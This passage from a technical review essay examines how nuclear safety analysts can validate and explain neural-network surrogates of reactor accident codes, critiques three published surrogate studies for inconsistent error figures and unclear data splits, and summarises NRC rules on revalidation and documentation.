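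The check is harder for a surrogate that steps through time. Its inputs are pressures, temperatures and water levels, and an analyst usually cannot change one of these partway through a code run without making the plant's state inconsistent. The analyst can instead change an earlier cause, such as the time at which a pump fails, run both the code and the surrogate from there, and compare how much their results change. For a severe accident code, the change in results has to be large enough to stand out from the scatter among nearly identical runs.

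### Interpretable models or demonstrated reliability

Some researchers think explaining an opaque model is the wrong aim. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read from the start. An explanation that agreed with an opaque model everywhere would be the same model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities.

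The philosopher Alex John London replied that doctors have long used treatments such as aspirin without knowing how they worked. In his view, careful evidence that a system is accurate and reliable matters more than an account of its reasoning. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is only a means to aims such as justified trust, which people can often reach more directly.

For a surrogate with few inputs, the developer can easily follow Rudin's advice by fitting a polynomial or a sum of plotted curves first, and moving to a neural network only if the simpler model's error is too large. This also fits the joint regulators' preference for simple technology. But a readable model can be badly wrong, as the linear surrogate that Cannamela and colleagues fitted to Cathare was, and a short formula is unlikely to reproduce 72 hours of a severe accident.

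Rudin's argument for interpretable models also has an unusual answer here, because the original code is already more readable than the surrogate. A reviewer can examine the code's equations and closure relations one by one, even if the result of a whole run is hard to follow. When an analyst reruns the code for the worst accidents, the reviewer can also use those runs to find the reasons for the temperatures.

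London's position suits surrogates better than medicine in one respect, because the code supplies the right answer for any input in its range. The developer can therefore bound the failure rate without explaining any prediction. But test runs can share a flaw with the training data, as they did with heated length in the critical heat flux benchmark. Examining how the predictions depend on heated length could expose the flaw that such tests miss.

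Demonstrated reliability should therefore decide whether a safety calculation may use the surrogate, and explanations should help the developer find where that demonstration is too weak. If SHAP gives an implausible input a large value, the next step is to run the code with different values of that input. The explanation should not replace those runs, particularly as the joint regulators warn that people may trust an AI system so completely that they stop verifying it, which a fluent explanation could encourage.

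*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an international exercise that came to a similar view. Regulators, plant operators and technologists worked through a mock safety case for an AI system that detects anomalies in plant data. They considered explainability important for every use but insufficient on its own where the consequences for safety are higher. For those uses they wanted independent barriers, such as physics models that corroborate the AI's output. They also suggested data audits and tight limits on the conditions of use. The exercise concerned live monitoring, but an accident surrogate is easier to corroborate because there is usually time to run the code.

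### Hybrid and physics-constrained surrogates

A middle course is to build some known physics into the surrogate. The reviewer can then read part of the model, and some kinds of error become smaller or impossible. Each design leaves other errors open:

| Design | What it provides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training penalty for violating an equation | Smaller violations where training checked them | Larger violations elsewhere |
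| Outputs constructed to conserve mass | An exact mass balance | Water in the wrong place |
| Forced rising or falling trend | No reversals in that trend | A real reversal disappears |
| Known formula with a learned correction | A readable first estimate | A large error in either part |

The most common design adds a penalty to the training. The network minimizes

data error + λ × violation of the physical equations

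where the developer chooses λ. Ayodeji and colleagues describe one such method, which needs no simulation data, as producing solutions that observe conservation laws. That is true only approximately. Training checks the equations at a finite number of points and can accept a small violation in one place to reduce the total elsewhere. If λ is too small, the penalty has little effect, and if it is too large, the network may satisfy the equations well and match the code poorly.

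A stronger approach is to construct the outputs so that they always satisfy a physical law. For example, a network could predict only the fraction of the vessel's water that leaves in each step, and conventional software would subtract that amount from the vessel and add it to the containment, so no water could vanish. But if the code sends 40 of 100 tonnes to the containment and the surrogate sends 20 (illustrative figures), the surrogate conserves mass and may still show water covering fuel that is exposed in the code.

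Forcing a surrogate to follow an expected trend can introduce errors, even when the expectation is reasonable. For example, a developer might require the peak cladding temperature to rise with the size of the break. But Marrel and colleagues found the most dangerous combination of inputs at a break size near the middle of its range, and a surrogate with this constraint could not reproduce such a peak.

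In a hybrid with a known formula, the reviewer can at least see how much the network changes the formula's answer. A large correction is a reason to rerun the code or look for experiments. The answer can still be wrong when the correction is small, as in the hybrid with the Biasi correlation, which kept that formula's enormous errors. The developer can limit the harm the network can do by capping the correction at, say, 20 percent, but this also prevents the network from fixing larger errors in the formula.

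The outputs of a physically constrained surrogate still need to be explained. *Physics-informed neural network for predicting fatigue life* (2025), a study of reactor steels, combines a physics-informed network with SHAP. The constraints leave the network some freedom in how it uses its inputs. A surrogate's developer has to check this use of inputs against the original code, especially for the figure of merit, which a conservation law alone rarely determines.

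## Reviewing a finished surrogate: published accident studies

A reviewer usually sees a surrogate only after its developer has finished it, and has to judge it from a report. Five questions cover most of what that report should answer:

1. How did the developer split the accidents between training and testing? If states from one accident appear in both sets, the test is too easy.
2. Is there a permitted range, and does software enforce it? Test scores apply only to inputs like those in the test.
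3. Does the analyst add the surrogate's error to the result? Without it, the calculated margin may be too large.
4. Did the analyst rerun the limiting cases in the original code? Those results contain no surrogate error.
5. Did anyone check the sensitivity results and explanations against the original code? Otherwise they describe only the surrogate.

The three surrogates reviewed here come from research papers, and none of their developers asked a regulator to accept them. The studies are therefore not at fault if they don't state a permitted range, but anyone who wanted to use one of the surrogates in a safety case would have to supply one. "Not reported" means only that the paper doesn't give the information.

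### Ruptured steam generator tubes in the APR1400

In a pressurized water reactor, hot coolant flows through thousands of thin tubes in the steam generators and boils the water outside them. If tubes rupture, radioactive coolant leaks to the steam side and can escape to the air when the steam safety valves open. In *AI-Assisted Forecasting of a Mitigated Multiple Steam Generator Tube Rupture Scenario*, Spisak and Diab (2025) trained neural networks to forecast a rupture of five tubes in the APR1400, a South Korean reactor.

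Spisak and Diab simulated the accident with RELAP5/SCDAPSIM, a relative of RELAP5 that can also model core damage. They used DAKOTA, a statistics program from Sandia National Laboratories, to draw values for 32 uncertain inputs by Latin hypercube sampling. The uncertainty analysis used 181 runs, the number Wilks's formula requires when the analyst takes the fifth-highest result as the bound. The safety valves stayed closed in every run. For the networks, Spisak and Diab ran 600 simulations of 14,000 seconds each.

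Each network receives the last ten seconds of 18 quantities (17 plant variables and the time) and predicts one of those variables one second ahead. The predicted variables are the coolant's pressure, its temperature, and the share of steam at the top of the reactor vessel, which operators cannot measure accurately during an accident. Spisak and Diab compared three network designs and reported accuracies of at least 98.8 percent and an R² of at least 0.998. They chose the design that trained about four times as fast as the others.

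The accuracy figure is hard to interpret because it is the average prediction divided by the average true value. A network that was 1 MPa too high half the time and 1 MPa too low the other half would score 100 percent. The task is also easy, because the network receives the latest value of the variable it has to predict. If the coolant cools by 150 K in 11,000 seconds (illustrative figures), copying the last temperature gives an average error of about 0.014 K. A reviewer would want to know how much better the network is than copying, and how far it drifts when it simulates a whole accident using its own predictions as inputs. Spisak and Diab report neither, but they say a model that did not need the predicted variable as an input would be more practical.

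They used 80 percent of the data for training and 20 percent for testing, without saying whether they kept accidents whole. Spisak and Diab's preprint of December 2024, which has the same title, contains a clue. It lists 8,316,584 training samples and 2,072,138 test samples. An accident recorded every second from 0 to 14,000 seconds has 14,001 rows, and

594 × 14,001 − 10 = 8,316,584

148 × 14,001 − 10 = 2,072,138

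The numbers fit a split by whole accidents, which is the right method, but that would mean 742 accidents instead of 600. The data also seem to have been prepared incorrectly. Cutting each accident into ten-second windows separately would remove ten samples per accident, but only ten are missing from each set, so some windows probably begin in one accident and end in the next. At each of the 147 joins between accidents in the test set, the network would have to predict a sudden return from a cooled plant to full pressure.

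Such joins could explain an oddity in the scores. For the chosen design's pressure predictions, the mean squared error is 0.0016 and the mean absolute error is 0.0019, apparently in units of the standard deviation. The largest error must be at least the first figure divided by the second, which is 0.84 standard deviations, so most predictions must be almost exact and a few badly wrong. The network is better than its squared error suggests if the bad predictions lie at the joins, but if they lie at the reactor trip or the restart of the pumps, it fails just when the plant changes fastest. Plotting the largest errors against time would show where they occur. At least one printed score is certainly wrong, because another design has a mean absolute error of 0.0895 for pressure but a root-mean-square error of only 0.041, and the mean absolute error cannot exceed the root-mean-square error.

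To explain the predictions, Spisak and Diab used integrated gradients. This method moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′, often all zeros, to the actual input x, and adds up the change in the output F that each input causes on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For F = x₁x₂, a baseline of zero and an actual input of (2, 3), the output is 6 and each input has a contribution of 3. As with SHAP, the contributions add up to the difference in output from the baseline, and the intermediate points may be states that cannot occur in a plant.

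For coolant pressure, the pressure in the damaged steam generator had the largest positive contribution, and the flows through two coolant pumps had the largest negative ones. Spisak and Diab reason that the pumps cool the system and so lower its pressure. But the operators restart the pumps about 6,550 seconds into the accident, so the network may have learned only that restarted pumps go with the late, low-pressure phase. Simulations that restart the pumps earlier and later could distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports none. Spisak and Diab recommend adding SHAP as a second method, but that too would test only the network.

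They also noticed that accuracy varied slightly from one training session to the next, and left uncertainty bounds to future work.

### Temperatures inside a pressurizer wall

The pressurizer is a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's coolant. In *Data-Driven and Physics-Informed Surrogate Modeling for Heat Conduction in the Pressurizer Wall*, Thulu and Wu (2026) wanted to predict temperatures inside the pressurizer's steel wall within milliseconds, so that engineers could assess the wall's integrity during an accident. They simulated three accidents with RELAP5-3D: a total loss of power, a loss of coolant, and both together. The code supplied the temperatures of the wall's inner and outer surfaces, and a separate heat conduction program calculated the temperature at 100 points across the 15 cm between them.

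Thulu and Wu compared three surrogates: a cubic polynomial, an ordinary neural network and a physics-informed network, whose training penalized violations of the heat equation at 5,000 points. Each surrogate takes the time, the position in the wall and the two surface temperatures, and returns the temperature at that position. The surrogates replace only the conduction program, because the surface temperatures must still come from RELAP5-3D or instruments.

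| Model | Root-mean-square error (abstract) | Largest error (abstract) | Different figures in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic polynomial | 7.50 K | 193.6 K | Largest error 200.45 K |
| Ordinary network | 1.04 K | 24.8 K | Root-mean-square error 0.86 K, largest error 44.4 K |
| Physics-informed network | 5.66 K | 89.7 K | Root-mean-square error 3.55 K |

Some of the figures may refer to different parts of the data. The ordinary network is the most accurate in either set.

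Thulu and Wu divided the data into training, tuning and test sets but do not say how. Three accidents of 10,000 seconds, saved every second at 100 points, would give about three million temperatures. If the split was random, almost every test temperature had a neighbor in the training set that was one second or 1.5 mm away. A stricter test would be to train the surrogate on the loss of power and the loss of coolant, then have it predict the combined accident.

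Thulu and Wu consider the physics-informed network more trustworthy for safety work, although its errors are about five times as large. Their training temperatures come from a numerical solution of the heat equation. A network that reproduced those temperatures perfectly would also satisfy the equation, apart from numerical error, so satisfying it cannot justify the larger errors.

A better argument for the physics-informed network is that thermal stress depends on temperature differences, so a network with small temperature errors can still give poor stresses. If the predictions at two points 1.5 mm apart are wrong by 1 K in opposite directions, the calculated gradient is off by about 1,300 K per meter, compared with an average gradient of about 1,800 K per meter at the start of the accidents. Thulu and Wu observed that the ordinary network's predictions sometimes oscillated or overshot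 during rapid cooling, while those of the physics-informed network stayed smooth. They inferred this from plots and gave no error for the gradient or the stress, so the case for the physics-informed network is plausible but unproven.

A reviewer should also ask which condition the conduction calculation applied at the wall's outer surface. The equations treat that surface as insulated, yet the wall starts in a steady state at about 592 K inside and 318 K outside. An insulated wall in a steady state would have the same temperature throughout. Elsewhere, Thulu and Wu describe using the surface temperatures from RELAP5-3D instead. If the training penalty included the insulated condition, it pulled the physics-informed network away from its training data, which could account for part of the network's error.

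The time step raises a similar doubt. The explicit method that Thulu and Wu describe is stable only if

αΔt/Δr² ≤ ½

where α is the thermal diffusivity, Δt the time step and Δr the distance between points. With a typical value for carbon steel of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s, a step of 1 second and a spacing of 1.5 mm, the left side is about 5. The calculation would have blown up, so the program probably took much shorter steps than the paper gives. Repeating it with half the step and twice the number of points would show whether the training data are sound.

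Thulu and Wu leave uncertainty estimates to later work and state that practical use would require validation against experiments or plant data.

### Peak cladding temperature after a large pipe break

*Using Machine Learning to Predict the Fuel Peak Cladding Temperature* (Sallehhudin and Diab, 2021) is an early example and comes closest to the licensing calculations described so far. Sallehhudin and Diab wanted to quantify uncertainty for a large pipe break in the APR1400 with less computation, and later to support operators. They started 5,000 runs of the South Korean code MARS-KS with randomly drawn values of 19 inputs, such as decay heat and the temperature of the emergency water. Their neural network predicts only the peak cladding temperature.

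Each run supplies one temperature, so a random split cannot divide an accident's data between the training and test sets. Sallehhudin and Diab used 3,022 runs for training, 202 for tuning and 332 for testing. Their best results, with 9 to 11 inputs, had an R² of about 0.9 and a mean squared error of about 0.002, with temperatures scaled from 0 for the coolest run to 1 for the hottest. Readers cannot convert this error to kelvin because the paper does not give the coolest temperature. As an illustration, if the temperatures spanned 600 K, the root mean squared error of about 0.045 would be 27 K.

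The scores for different numbers of inputs are also hard to compare. The networks with nine and eleven inputs have almost the same mean squared error (0.00186 and 0.00185) but different R² values (0.935 and 0.891). On the same runs, nearly equal errors would give nearly equal R² values, so either the scores come from different runs or one of them is wrong.

Accuracy near the safety limit matters more. Sallehhudin and Diab found that the network with all 19 inputs tended to underestimate high temperatures, which they call problematic for safety. Only two runs came very close to the limit of 1,477 K, at 1,451.8 and 1,462.3 K. The test set contained 332 of the 3,556 completed runs, so there is an 82 percent chance that it included neither of these two.

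The other 1,444 runs failed. Sallehhudin and Diab do not say why, or whether the failures clustered in part of the input space. They argue that the sample meets the US criterion of 95 percent probability with 95 percent confidence because the average temperature settled after about 2,000 runs. But a stable average is weak evidence about the hottest 5 percent of results. If the completed runs were a random sample, roughly the 156th highest temperature would be a valid bound, without any surrogate. But they may not be a random sample, and with 29 percent of the runs missing, more than the allowed 5 percent of results could lie above that bound.

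The 5,000 runs took about three days on 24 processors, or roughly 21 minutes per run if all the processors were busy. The 59 runs needed for a single Wilks bound would have taken about an hour on the same processors, so this surrogate would save time only if it were used for many analyses.

Sallehhudin and Diab ranked the inputs by their Spearman correlation with the temperatures from MARS-KS, so the ranking describes the original code. They used it to choose the network's inputs.

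### The three sets of answers

| Point of review | Steam generator tubes (Spisak and Diab) | Pressurizer wall (Thulu and Wu) | Pipe break (Sallehhudin and Diab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecasting an accident | Fast wall temperatures for integrity checks | Cheaper uncertainty analysis |
| Code runs for the surrogate | 600 | 3, plus conduction calculations | 5,000 started, 3,556 completed |
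| Inputs | 18 quantities over 10 seconds | Time, position, two surface temperatures | Up to 19 uncertain inputs, best with 9 to 11 |
| Output | Pressure, temperature or steam share one second later | Temperature at one point in the wall | Peak cladding temperature |
| Reported accuracy | R² of at least 0.998 | R² of 0.978 to 0.9996 | R² of about 0.9 |
| Split of the accidents | 80/20, and the preprint's numbers fit whole accidents | Method not reported | Random, by whole run |
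| Permitted range stated and enforced | Not reported | Not reported | Sampling ranges listed, enforcement not reported |
| Surrogate error added to a result | Not reported, bounds left to future work | Not reported, estimates left to future work | Not reported |
| Limiting cases rerun in the code | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sensitivity or explanation checked against the code | Explanation supported by physical reasoning only | No sensitivity analysis or explanation reported | Input ranking calculated from the code's runs |

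The missing error estimate would be easiest to supply for the pipe break. Once someone had explained the failed runs, 99 new calibration runs would take about two hours on the same computer. The steam generator surrogate would have to run through new accidents on its own predictions from start to finish, with one error counted per accident. For the pressurizer wall, three accidents are too few to calibrate an error estimate, so the developer would first have to decide which range of accidents the surrogate should cover and simulate many more accidents in that range.

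### What reopens a finished validation

Under NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), a guide for the agency's own reviewers, developers have to test one frozen version of an evaluation model because even "small" changes can alter results that nobody expected them to affect. If the NRC has already approved a model, reviewers can review only the new material, provided it doesn't invalidate the approval or the approved range. For a minor change, the developer may need to repeat only the tests of the affected phenomena and a selection of others to check for side effects.

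That selection matters especially for a neural network, because retraining can change every weight and shift predictions anywhere in the permitted range. By contrast, correcting one heat transfer formula in a code leaves the other formulas unchanged.

| Change | What the developer can keep | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New code version | The list of inputs and the test design | Rerun a sample of inputs, and refit if the results have moved |
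| Changed plant model | Possibly the network's design | Rerun a sample, and add the changed feature as an input if it will vary |
| New scenario | Results for the old scenarios, if the surrogate stays the same | Test the new scenario, and train on it if necessary |
| Retraining | The code runs | Repeat the tests and the error estimate |
| Different figure of merit | The code runs, if they saved the new quantity | Test the new output and estimate its error |

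When a new version of the code is released, the developer can run it on 59 random inputs that the old version has already run. If no result changes by more than 5 °C (all temperatures here are illustrative), the developer has 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of inputs change by no more than that. The allowance for error should then include the 5 °C. If the new version consistently predicts temperatures 25 °C higher, a surrogate that was within 15 °C of the old version is now 10 to 40 °C below the new one.

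A changed plant model is easier to overlook. If engineers replace a pump or change the pressure at which a valve opens, a surrogate that doesn't take that feature as an input will keep predicting the old plant's behavior. The numerical inputs may all stay within range, in which case only the guard's list of fixed conditions can stop the run.

A new scenario can likewise appear to fall within the training data. Spisak and Diab trained their networks on five ruptured tubes and one schedule of operator actions. With three ruptured tubes, or an operator who acts half an hour late, the pressures and flows might each stay within their training ranges but follow a different sequence.

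Retraining creates a new surrogate even if the data and the design stay the same. The developer can reuse the old test runs only if they did not influence the retraining. Showing that the new surrogate predicts higher temperatures in one region is also not enough, since the NRC guide warns that conservatism in one part of a model does not make the whole model conservative.

A surrogate needs separate evidence for each new figure of merit because accuracy in one quantity does not guarantee accuracy in another. For example, the size of the pressurizer surrogates' stress errors cannot be inferred from their temperature errors.

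In the United States, a plant's owner must also report changes to an accepted model for emergency core cooling. Under the regulation in the eCFR, a change is significant if its effect, or the sum of the absolute effects of successive changes, exceeds 50 °F (28 °C). Changes of +12, −10 and +8 °C would therefore count as 30 °C, although the net change is 10 °C. The owner must report a significant change within 30 days, with a proposed schedule for a new analysis or other action, and smaller changes at least once a year. A developer who refits a surrogate inside such a model would have to track the effects in the same way. The rules may soon change. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC hopes to bring a final version of its July 2026 proposal to the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

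### Records for reproducing the surrogate

The NRC guide sets a useful standard for documentation, which is that a qualified engineer must be able to understand it without asking the person who wrote it. For a surrogate, the developer should keep:

- the code version, its options, the plant model, the sampled inputs and the outcome of every run, including failed ones
- the numbers of the runs in each data set, the window length, any discarded variables and the constants used for scaling
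- the network's design, trained weights, random seeds and software versions, with the scores of the rejected candidates
- the code's result and the surrogate's prediction for every test and calibration run
- the permitted range, the fixed conditions, the guard's settings and a dated list of changes.

With these records, a reviewer can first load the trained weights and rerun the predictions, which should match the stored ones to within rounding. Recalculating the scores from the individual predictions takes minutes and would resolve the contradictions in all three studies. The reviewer can then rerun a few accidents in the original code, including some that failed, to check that the archived plant model produced the training data.

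Retraining is a weaker check because it may not reproduce the same weights, even from the same seed. Parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding differences grow during training. The reviewer should therefore compare the new network's errors with the spread of errors among several networks the developer trained the same way.

All three papers list their networks' main settings but refer readers to the authors for data or further information. This is common in research, but a safety case needs an archive that remains usable when the authors are no longer available.

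The NRC guide also requires a procedure for correcting errors. For this, the plant's owner needs a register of which version of the surrogate each safety analysis used, so that if one version has a fault, the owner can find every result that depends on it.
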